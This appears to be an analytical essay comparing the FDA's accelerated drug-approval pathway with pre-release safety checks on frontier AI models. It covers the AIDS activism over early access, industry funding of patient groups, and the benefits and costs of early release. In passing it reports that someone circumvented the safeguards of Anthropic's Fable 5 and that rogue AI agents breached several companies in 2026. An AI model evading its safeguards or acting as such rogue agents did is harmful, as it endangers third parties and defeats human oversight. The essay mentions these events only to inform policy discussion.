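# User demand and safety checks before release: what accelerated drug approval shows about AI models

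## Checks before release and how demand reaches them

A pre-release check is a test, review or approval that should come before a product goes on sale or opens to the general public. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, reviews new medicines and can keep them off the market. Checks on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, happen mainly at the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. User demand is what people who want a product ask for or show they want through their behaviour. In both fields, they sometimes want the product sooner than the check allows. User demand differs from public opinion, which includes people who will never use the product, and from competition between firms to launch first.

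Drug regulators have faced such demand for much longer than AI developers have. Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal procedure, called accelerated approval, that lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, provided that the company confirms the benefit afterwards. AI developers make a similar but looser arrangement when they release a model to a few customers and study what happens. Drug regulators' experience is therefore relevant to AI developers and governments, who now face the question of whether user demand or something else weakens the checks.

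### What the FDA has required since 1962

The FDA's power to hold a drug back grew out of two disasters. Sung (2005), in *Expediting Oncology Drug Approvals*, traces it to Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, which killed nearly a hundred people after being sold without safety testing. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency did not respond within sixty days, the company could sell the drug.

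The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere took for morning sickness. It caused short or missing limbs in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the American application, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was largely anecdotal. The company had already sent the drug to 1,200 American physicians without the agency's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to the drug.

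Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, with adequate and well-controlled clinical studies. They also needed the FDA's approval before selling it, whereas previously they could sell a drug if the agency did not object in time. The agency's time for review rose from 60 days to 180.

A company gathers its evidence for a drug in three phases of human trials. In Phase 1, twenty to eighty volunteers take the drug so that researchers can learn how the body handles it and what dose is safe. Phase 2 tests it in small groups of patients who have the disease and gives a first idea of whether it works, but usually includes too few people for statistical proof. Phase 3 enrols from a hundred to several thousand patients and provides that proof. The three phases take about five years on average,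 according to Sung. Many people with a fatal illness will not live that long, and the dispute over early access is largely about whether to wait for Phase 3.

Both laws were passed after drugs had harmed people and public anger had created pressure for more testing. Patients who want a drug they cannot yet get create pressure for less testing.

### From the AIDS protests to the 1992 rule

At first such patients got little. In the 1970s many people with cancer believed in Laetrile, a drug that no controlled study had shown to have any effect. The FDA refused to approve it, patients sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to make an exception for the terminally ill. From 1977 the agency let doctors apply for experimental drugs on compassionate grounds, one patient at a time. But the applications took a lot of work, and companies had to supply the drug free. Sung reports that most observers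 judged the scheme a failure.

AIDS changed the scale of the problem. By the end of 1988 the disease had killed more than 62,000 people in the United States, according to a later official count that Yandell cites in *Picking Up the Pace*. On 11 October of that year activists blocked the entrances of FDA headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, in the first national action of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the crowd at about 1,500, while *1000 Challenge FDA; 176 Arrested*, a newspaper report from later that month, gives 1,000 protesters and 176 arrests in its headline. Protesters raised a black banner that read "Federal Death Administration", according to the Los Angeles Times report *Police Arrest AIDS Protesters Blocking Access to FDA Offices*.

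AIDS activists wanted the FDA to release experimental drugs and speed up research and approval. Yandell reports that they also wanted the agency to stop requiring placebo groups in AIDS trials, in which patients receive a dummy treatment for comparison. That would have changed the evidence as well as its timing, and activists later split over how much evidence to give up.

A week after the protest, the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses based on Phase 2 results. The protest probably influenced the FDA less than the timing suggests, because an agency is unlikely to draft such a policy in seven days, and Sung describes political pressure that had grown with the epidemic. The protest shows what patients wanted, but it is weaker evidence of why the FDA acted.

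The agency went on to approve two AIDS drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, while studies of whether patients did better were still running. It based the approvals on a rise in patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In December 1992, the FDA made this practice a general rule in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). Most of the 54 comments it had received on the proposal supported the aim. One critic objected that the rule would allow "belief rather than evidence" to support the claim that a drug works. The agency replied that the legal standard had not changed and that officials would only be judging whether a different type of data met it. Another commenter thought "conditional approval" was a more honest name, but the FDA kept "accelerated" because it considered speed, not the conditions, the essence of the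 proposal.

### Accelerated approval, step by step

Accelerated approval relies on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for what matters to the patient, such as survival. This saves time because doctors can see a tumour shrink long before they can tell whether patients live longer. The FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), grades such measurements by how well they predict benefit. Lower blood pressure predicts fewer strokes so reliably that a drug can win ordinary approval on it. But when a fever-reducing drug lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection, the lower temperature is no evidence that the infection is improving. Accelerated approval is for measurements between these two, where an effect is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Experts can misjudge that likelihood. In 1992 the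 FDA cited a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, in which more of the treated patients died.

The FDA then decides whether to approve the drug. It may first consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who vote in public and whose advice the agency may reject. The 1992 rule did not require this, though officials expected to consult a committee in most cases. Approval gives the company full permission to sell the drug. The drug no longer counts as experimental, and doctors can prescribe it in the ordinary way, though its label must describe the uncertainty about its benefit. Because the trials before approval are often smaller or shorter than usual, officials may know less about rare or delayed side effects. Some patients will also run risks with a drug that turns out not to help them.

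In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps patients. Researchers usually do this by directly measuring the outcome that the surrogate was supposed to predict. In 1992 the FDA expected that these trials would normally be under way by the time of approval, and a 2022 reform gave it the power to require this.

If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA lifts the requirement and the drug moves to regular approval, which officials call conversion. The FDA may withdraw the approval through an expedited procedure if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence, if it advertises the drug misleadingly, or if other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective. Withdrawal is not automatic, so after a failed trial officials must decide whether to withdraw approval of a drug that patients are already taking. Cancer patients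 in particular came to depend on the pathway. Sung counted in 2005 that nearly a third of the sixty cancer drugs the FDA had approved since 1995 had reached the market through it.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

No American statute requires an agency to approve an AI model before the public can use it, but releases of frontier models tend to follow a common sequence of steps.

The developer's own staff test the model first. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and check whether the safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring) hold up against people who try to get round them. For the largest developers, this step has been partly governed by law since 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. According to a California Legislature analysis, the law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for its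 frontier models. The company still decides much of what the framework promises, so the law mainly makes voluntary promises binding. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The next check is testing by outside evaluators. The testing period is the time they have with a finished or nearly finished model before its release. The federal government's evaluators work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department called CAISI until 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the government access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New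 Order* (2026). All five take part by choice, and the White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, left government testing voluntary. CAISSI is small compared with the FDA. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), said its staff were reporting informally to the White House.

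The developer publishes a safety report at or before launch. In California, every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California’s SB 53*. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, says the report's contents include a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive information. Steptoe's lawyers consider the European Union's rules for general-purpose models the nearest equivalent. California requires developers to publish the report, but no official has to read it and agree with it before the model is released.

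Many developers then practise staged release, opening the model to small groups first and to more people as evidence comes in, until anyone may sign up (general access). No statute prescribes this sequence, but in 2026 it stopped being purely the developer's choice. That year the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public access. Two weeks later, in June, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 model only to selected partners because the government had asked it to, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that, after the export controls, such a request is voluntary in name only. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation had drawn much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should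 Be Done* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily test the claim because the White House's framework for testing models, completed in August, was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Four routes from users to the check

Patients can make demands of the FDA directly. They testify before advisory committees, comment on proposed rules, sign petitions and, as in 1988, block the agency's doors. Everyone can see who is asking and for what, and officials can answer, as the FDA did when it replied to commenters in 1992. The current procedure for withdrawing an accelerated approval also includes a public comment period. AI users have no comparable formal way to be heard before a model is released. They complain online or petition a company that doesn't have to reply.

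Demand also reaches reviewers through politicians, who, unlike patients, can change the reviewers' instructions. Congress wrote accelerated approval into statute in 1997. In 2012 it told the FDA to consider how severe or rare a disease is and whether patients have other treatments, which made need part of the legal test. User demand is hard to separate from other interests when politicians act. A governor who vetoes an AI bill may have listened to users, to developers or to neither. Politicians can also slow a product down. The government was responsible for the GPT-5.6 preview, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced to the public as "bad news".

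Demand can also act through revenue, without anyone having to argue for release. Sung cites an estimate from Tufts University that a company spends $802 million on average between starting research on a drug and winning approval. It cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, so the money it expects from patients and insurers gives it a reason to press for an early decision. The FDA's reviewers have no share in those sales, whereas an AI developer's subscriptions and fees go to the same organisation whose staff run the internal tests and decide whether the model is ready.

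Usage data have no close counterpart in drug review. Most people use a frontier model through servers that the developer runs or can monitor, so the developer can see how often they return, which answers they rate highly, which of two versions they prefer and when they cancel. Users can reveal a preference within hours of a change, without meaning to request anything, and the developer can train the next version on it. An FDA reviewer is separated from patients by the company, the doctor and the pharmacy, and after approval receives mostly study results and reports of side effects. Usage data can also help with safety, since they may reveal misuse or a fault that the tests missed. But they record what people do, which is not always what they would choose on reflection, and outsiders see the data only if the company decides to share them.

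### Where drugs and models differ

A drug's composition stays the same after approval, so evidence about it accumulates, and a confirmatory trial can settle a question that the first trials left open. Developers keep updating a model and its safeguards after release, so a test result may soon describe a version that nobody uses. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a new transparency report for a substantially modified model. Being able to update a model also gives developers an advantage that drug makers lack, because they can often repair a fault without withdrawing the product.

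The other difference is who bears the risk. A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it. An AIDS patient who asked for an unproven drug in 1988 was offering to take the risk himself, which gave his request much of its moral force. A model can do third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither used it nor agreed to its risks. In the summer of 2026, rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, breached several companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. No user of those agents could have accepted the risk on the companies' behalf. Drugs can do third-party harm too. The children whom thalidomide injured had never chosen to take it, and their case led Congress to demand proof before sale.

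## Finding out who is asking and what they want

Officials and developers need to know who is making a demand before they can weigh it. People with the same illness can want different things, and the group that speaks for them may take money from the company whose drug is under review. In AI, what companies call demand may come partly from competitors and investors.

### How patient pressure affects the FDA

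In "Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval" (July 2002), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied whether organised patients get drugs sooner. He models a review as a decision about when to stop waiting. Waiting gives the FDA more information about a drug, and approving a dangerous one would do lasting damage to the agency's reputation. But patients and journalists can attack the agency for delay. The better organised the patients, the stronger this pressure and the sooner the FDA should approve the drug.

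Carpenter said in the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002) that "the better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results". He said, for example, that the FDA took longer to review asthma medicines than arthritis medicines, although asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays. He attributed this to arthritis patients being older, richer and more politically active. Need also mattered, since drugs for diseases that kept people in hospital longer tended to win approval sooner. Carpenter rejected the idea that a large market speeds up approval. If it did, he argued, the FDA would have approved Viagra many times faster than Gleevec, a drug for a fairly rare leukaemia.

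The asthma comparison proves little by itself because the two diseases differ in so many ways, but a larger follow-on study gives some support to the general point. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed review times for 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including drugs that the FDA had not approved, which earlier academic studies had left out. It used duration models, which estimate how the chance of approval changes as a review goes on and what shortens the wait.

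Large firms did get faster approvals, and two factors explained as much as 70% of their advantage. Reviewers already knew these firms from previous applications, and the FDA favoured the first drugs for a disease, when patients have no treatment and press hardest for one. After the FDA approved AZT in 1987, political pressure over AIDS drugs fell and the agency took longer to approve the next ones, at least until 1992. The study found no consistent evidence that a firm's own political influence, measured partly by its lobbying budget, affected approval times.

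These results concern the time between a company's application and the FDA's decision. The company has usually finished the trials it is relying on before it applies. The FDA may review a drug faster by giving it more staff and attention, without accepting weaker evidence. The two studies therefore show that organised patients can get a drug decided on sooner, which is a smaller effect than lowering the standard it has to meet. Some scholars, whom *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* calls "disease-politics theorists", go further and credit patient groups, above all AIDS activists, with changing the FDA's procedures and its outlook.

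### Who pays the patient groups

Most large patient groups in the United States take money from the companies that make the products their members want. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 groups with revenues of at least $7.5 million a year. Of these, 86 (83%) reported support from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Another 13 gave no information about donors, and only one stated that it refused industry money. At least 39% had a current or former industry executive on the board. Matthew McCoy, the lead author, suggested in the KFF Health News article *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma* that industry ties influence how these groups speak for patients.

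It is harder to tell how much the groups depend on this money. Of the 59 that published amounts, 23 definitely received at least $1 million a year from industry, but only 11 definitely received a tenth or more of their income from it. Many gave ranges too broad to show whether they reached these levels. Smaller groups look similar. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* describes a survey, published in 2017 and answered by 289 leaders of groups whose median revenue was about $300,000. Two-thirds of the groups had some industry funding, and 12% of those got more than half their income from it. Only 8% of the leaders said they felt pressure to go along with donors, though leaders may not notice such pressure or want to admit it.

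Newer counts come mostly from Europe. Gentilini and Parvanova (2023), in *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, traced payments from 74 companies to 341 British groups in 2020. Makowska, Mulinari and Ozieranski (2024), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to Patient Organizations in Poland*, found that 33 companies reported paying about €13.7 million to 273 groups between 2012 and 2020, with nearly half going to ten groups. Some umbrella bodies depend almost completely on industry. According to *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*, the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations got 98% of its funding from industry in 2022. But *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a review of the research, concludes that most groups do not depend financially on companies.

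None of these counts shows that the money changes what a group says. A company can fund people who already agree with it, so that their views get more attention than those of patients who disagree. An official listening to testimony would hear the same thing either way. McCoy and colleagues propose stricter disclosure for groups that testify before federal advisory committees, which would at least let the committee give their testimony less weight.

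### How AIDS activists divided over saquinavir

Companies can also shape demand by controlling who gets a drug before approval. In the early 1990s many people with AIDS wanted zalcitabine (ddC), which the Swiss company Roche was developing. Expanded access programmes supply unapproved drugs to patients outside the trials, but Roche refused to open one for ddC until shortly before the FDA's hearing. Thousands of people took black-market ddC instead. Anyone who wanted a reliable supply had an obvious reason to ask for approval.

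Mark Harrington, an activist with the Treatment Action Group (TAG) in New York, represented patients at the advisory committee's hearing on ddC in April 1992. He saw no evidence that the drug was safe and effective, but he voted to approve it for use with AZT because most activists wanted it. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, Harrington (2001) recalls a growing feeling that industry was manipulating desperate people into demanding "inadequately tested drugs". He adds that Roche never produced the proof it had promised after approval.

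The argument became public over Roche's next AIDS drug, saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor to reach human trials. Protease inhibitors block a different part of the virus's reproductive cycle from AZT and its relatives. In the spring of 1994 Roche had results from a trial of 302 people, in which saquinavir produced a modest rise in CD4 counts and a modest drop in the amount of virus. Fewer than 300 people had taken the drug, for less than six months. Roche prepared to apply for accelerated approval.

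On 16 June eight activists from TAG and three allied organisations asked the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, not to invite the application yet. In the Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994), they argued that a poorly studied drug can hurt patients whether or not they take it. People who refuse it may lose months of life if it works, and people who take it lose time and money and may harm themselves if it doesn't. Early approval could also spoil later research, because doctors would feel obliged to test each new protease inhibitor against saquinavir, whose benefit nobody had shown.

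TAG wanted a much bigger trial that would compare two doses of saquinavir with a placebo, while everyone could also take the older AIDS drugs. People who had run out of treatments would get saquinavir separately. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* gives the planned size as 18,000 people over two to five years. The proposal reversed the activists' 1988 position on placebo groups. "We were naive," Spencer Cox of TAG told the magazine. "There are standards for a reason."

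Other activists were furious. Roche faxed the letter to scores of organisations, and TAG became the most unpopular AIDS group in the country, according to Harrington (1996). The HIV magazine POZ described widespread fear that TAG was taking a promising treatment away. TAG's Gregg Gonsalves replied that two of its main opponents, Project Inform and ACT UP, had misrepresented the proposed trial and how far it would delay approval. At an FDA hearing in September, scores of activists spent two days attacking TAG's position.

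Most of the speakers wanted the drug sooner, but Harrington thought they were unrepresentative of people with HIV. In his 1996 account, he says that the activists who came to hearings had good doctors and the latest information. He argues that most people with HIV had neither, and that many did not want toxic, expensive drugs without clear evidence of benefit. This is plausible, but he cites no survey, and TAG had not asked those people either. Harrington later said that not consulting more widely before sending the letter was a mistake.

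The quarrel eased once activists separated access from approval. Both camps signed a petition for expanded access to saquinavir, a step POZ's *Kissy Kissy* described as a truce. TAG made an expanded access programme one of its conditions for supporting accelerated approval of a protease inhibitor. Harrington (1995) repeats the others in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir*: an acceptable safety record, good results on CD4 counts and virus levels, and a trial already well under way that could show whether patients lived longer or stayed well longer. Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 people to 3,000, and saquinavir reached the market late in 1995.

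Roche had chosen too low a dose, and little of the drug reached the bloodstream. Harrington, who is defending his own campaign, believes the delay spared thousands of people because, if they had started saquinavir a year earlier, their virus would have become resistant both to it and to the stronger drugs that arrived in early 1996. But a Roche trial showed in May 1996 that saquinavir, taken with an older drug, prolonged survival in people with advanced AIDS, some of whom might have gained from having it sooner. Roche's medical director, Laurent Fischer, argued this in POZ's *Roche Trap*, saying that there had been demand for wider access and that the drug had saved lives.

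Some of the strongest pressure for better evidence came from people with HIV. They had seen early approval work badly with ddC and expected to have to choose among several new drugs with no data to guide them.

### Users, the public and rival firms

AI has no equivalent of TAG. No organisation of users has studied how developers test their models and proposed a better test. That makes it easier to mistake other pressures for user demand.

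The general public mostly wants AI to slow down. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February. In it, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

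Many of the people who answered "too quickly" are users. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 63% of all adults answered "too quickly". Even if all 51% who did not use chatbots gave that answer, at least about a quarter of users must have given it too. At most about 4% of users answered "too slowly". Younger adults use ChatGPT more than older ones and are also more likely to expect AI to harm society.

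But both polls asked about AI in general, and someone can think the whole field is moving too fast and still want the newest model on the day it comes out. The polls make it unlikely that many users are pressing for faster progress, but they do not measure what users would say if a safety test delayed a particular model they were waiting for.

Developers' own staff blame competition. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They see the competition from inside, but the explanation also suits their employers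 because it shifts responsibility for slowing down from each company to the government, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Rivalry and user demand overlap because AI companies compete for users. A customer who moves to a newer chatbot gives every other developer a reason to hurry. But that customer has only chosen a better product and may know nothing about how either company tests its models. AIDS patients in 1988 wanted the FDA to move faster when almost no treatment was on the market, so their demand did not depend on a race between companies. An AI developer with no competitors would probably hurry much less, even if its users were just as keen.

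The disputes over releases in the summer of 2026 fit this pattern. The export controls came after someone found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, a flaw the company called "narrow". OpenAI said of the GPT-5.6 preview that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports both companies' objections but none from users, although a policy newsletter is more likely to cover a company's statement than a customer's complaint.

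Companies sometimes hold back a model despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Little evidence so far suggests that users are the main force weakening checks on AI models. The evidence that competition pushes developers to hurry is stronger than the evidence about which tests they have cut as a result.

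### OpenAI's promise of an adult mode

User demand is easier to see when people want a company to lift a particular restriction. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults who had verified their age. He said OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and called the change one example of "allowing more user freedom for adults". OpenAI had already relaxed its written rules on sexual content that February.

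Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, saw clear signs of demand. She cited a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told her that OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal from users". But Ji also thought the company might be protecting its market share and trying to win customers from companion apps. Elon Musk's xAI was already selling sexualised characters. Here too, it is hard to separate user demand from competitive pressure.

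Estimates of demand depend on who is surveyed. In the Pew survey, which covered the whole adult population, 10% of Americans used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Companionship is therefore a minority interest, though 4% is still millions of people, some of whom may care about it a great deal. Neither survey counted people who wanted erotica.

OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quoted a spokesperson who said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making the model more intelligent. OpenAI had therefore cited users both when it promised the feature and when it postponed it. Both statements could be true, since the adults who wanted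 erotica were a small part of ChatGPT's audience.

Other accounts point to objections from staff, advisers and investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, says that OpenAI's system for estimating age got about one user in ten wrong, which could have let children in. Models trained on sexual material also produced descriptions of illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. Advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachment. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and the article suggests their objection may have decided the matter. By September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

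So OpenAI did not release the product before the age check worked, even though it had publicly endorsed the demand for it. It is less clear that the check itself stopped the release. If the expected revenue had been larger, investors might have pushed for release instead, and OpenAI would still have decided whether a one-in-ten error rate was acceptable.

### What to ask about a demand

The number of people making a demand means little without the number they claim to speak for. Nearly 6,000 people signed a petition to keep OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, while 44% of American adults told Pew that they used ChatGPT. A small group may have a strong case, as people with rare diseases often do, but that case rests on how much they need the product. Officials and developers should also find out which users they aren't hearing from. The people at an FDA hearing have the time and knowledge to attend,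 and the people who complain online about a chatbot are probably among its heaviest users.

It also matters who pays the people speaking, and whether the company gives them any other way to get what they want. Patients asked for approval of Roche's drug ddC partly because Roche would not supply it until it was approved. An AI developer that offers a new model only through a full public launch could create the same kind of pressure.

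It also matters what people are asking for, because not every request requires weaker tests. Activists later demanded that Roche cut saquinavir's price by seven-eighths, to match how little of the drug the body absorbed. A company can meet a demand about price without changing a safety test. People who want access can sometimes have it while testing continues, through expanded access to a drug or a limited release of a model. But weakening the tests leaves everyone who uses the product later with less evidence, including people who would rather have waited.

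## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of early release

Delay can kill, which gives people who want a product early a strong argument. If a drug works, some patients die while the FDA waits for better evidence, and their deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a bad drug. They are harder to see because nobody can say which patients an unapproved drug would have saved, whereas relatives and journalists can name a patient who died from an approved one.

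### What patients gained from speed

Much of the support for this argument comes from HIV treatment. In the first randomised trial of AZT, one of the 145 people with AIDS who took the drug died within 24 weeks, compared with 19 of the 137 who took a placebo, according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*. Better drugs followed, and the FDA approved them quickly. It approved saquinavir in 97 days in December 1995, and Commissioner Kessler said the agency had learned to take "greater risks in exchange for greater potential health benefits". Three months later, it approved indinavir, a stronger drug of the same class, 42 days after receiving the application (FDA, 1996). People who took the new drugs in combination could keep the virus suppressed and expect a nearly normal lifespan.

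NIH's *AIDS Drugs Have Saved 3 Million Years of Life* (2006) reports a calculation that HIV care had added 2.8 million years of life in the United States since 1989. That is the benefit of all that care, and early approval accounts for only part of it.

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, is the best case from cancer for early release. Median survival with chronic myeloid leukaemia used to be three to five years, according to *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*. *The impact of introducing tyrosine kinase inhibitors on chronic myeloid leukemia survival* dates the FDA's approval of imatinib to May 2001, only a few months after the main comparative trial finished enrolling patients. *From fatal disease to functional cure* reports that after a median of 19 months, doctors could find no cells with the cancer's characteristic chromosome in 74% of patients on imatinib, against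 8.5% of those on the older treatment, and that 83% of the imatinib group were alive after ten years. Many patients would have died if the FDA had waited for the survival figures.

Most cancer drugs do much less. The largest estimate for the whole programme is that early access to cancer drugs gave about 911,000 American patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life, with a range of 148,000 to 368,000 depending on the assumptions. Johnson & Johnson paid for the study behind this estimate, which covered 69 treatments approved between 2006 and 2022, according to the company's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), a commentary from the National Pharmaceutical Council, a policy group that drug companies fund, treats the estimate as evidence that the programme works. It also cites an FDA figure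 that patients got life-saving cancer drugs a median of 3.1 years sooner.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, made an independent estimate for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. They looked at 90 accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020, used insurance claims to work out how many patients had taken each drug early, and applied the survival results from clinical trials. They estimated that 178,708 patients had gained 76,164 years of life.

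The totals differ so much mainly because the industry study counted five times as many patients. Naci and colleagues criticise that study for leaving out 47% of eligible approvals and for relying partly on non-randomised studies. But their own figures show a larger gain per patient, about five months of life compared with three and a half in the industry study. Both estimates support the claim that early approval has, on balance, lengthened lives.

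But patients benefited very unevenly. Three of the 90 approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the life-years gained in the Medicare study. Patients gained no time from 41 approvals and probably lost some from four. Estimates for a single cancer can also differ greatly. A conference abstract, *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, estimates that early approval added nearly 160,000 years of life for 233,305 people with breast cancer, or about eight months each. Naci and colleagues found a gain of 1,648 years for 31,245 people with breast cancer, or about 19 days each. Differences between younger and older patients are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so much of it probably comes from how the researchers modelled survival.

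### Patients who took drugs that did not help

Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, measured how often early release led patients to receive drugs whose benefit was never confirmed. They studied five accelerated approvals that were withdrawn after a confirmatory trial failed, using the electronic health records of 4,342 people with advanced cancer treated between May 2016 and March 2022. When patients who qualified for one of these drugs began a new treatment between its approval and withdrawal, the treatment included that drug 26.1% of the time, though the share varied by type of cancer.

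| Cancer | Drug | Treatments begun with the drug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | Pembrolizumab | 101 of 244 | 41.4% |
| Liver | Nivolumab | 323 of 832 | 38.8% |
| Small cell lung | Nivolumab | 129 of 546 | 23.6% |
| Breast (triple-negative) | Atezolizumab | 113 of 490 | 23.1% |
| Bladder | Atezolizumab | 695 of 3,096 | 22.5% |

These figures cover only five approvals that failed, so they don't show how often approvals fail. The Medicare study is a better guide to that. It found that 17% of patients who got a cancer drug early took one whose approval was later withdrawn, and the share was about 26% among patients treated in 2020. The number of failures has also grown. Parikh and colleagues counted 15 withdrawn cancer approvals since 2009, while *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports a total of 31 by August 2025.

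Patients who took a drug that later failed its confirmatory trial were not necessarily injured by it. Such a failure usually means that the drug did no better than the existing treatment, so a patient may have lost little. According to the National Pharmaceutical Council's commentary, companies also often run the confirmatory trial in people who are less ill than those who first got the drug, which makes a difference in survival harder to detect. However, neither Parikh and colleagues nor Naci and colleagues measured side effects, which can last for much of the time a dying patient has left.

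Some patients would have accepted this gamble and others would not. Forrest, Lagarde and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit*, asked 870 Americans who had had cancer, or had a relative or close friend with it, to choose between pairs of imaginary cancer drugs. Each drug might extend their lives by one to five months, but the drugs differed in how sure doctors were of this and how long the FDA would take to approve it. On average, people would wait about 22 months for high rather than very low certainty. Measuring survival takes roughly 11 months longer than measuring whether the tumour has stopped growing, so many of them would apparently accept that delay.

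If doctors were already moderately certain, however, people would wait only about five months for high certainty. Early approval therefore fits their wishes only when the surrogate is fairly reliable. Those with the least time to live were the least willing to wait. Only 21% of the sample had been diagnosed with cancer, and respondents might have answered differently about a drug that promised years instead of months.

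### How severity changes the tolerable rate of error

A stricter approval standard lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more effective ones, so a regulator has to choose how much of each error to accept. By convention, trial designers set the chance that a useless drug will pass at 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead calculated the chance that would minimise expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases.

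Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the same work, set out the method. Suppose that the decision will affect N patients. Approving a useless drug costs each of them c₁, the harm from side effects, and rejecting a useful drug costs each of them c₂, the harm from the disease it would have treated. Call the chance that a useless drug passes α and the chance that a useful one fails β. If the drug is as likely to be useful as useless before the trial, the expected harm from a wrong decision is:

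N × (½ × c₁ × α + ½ × c₂ × β)

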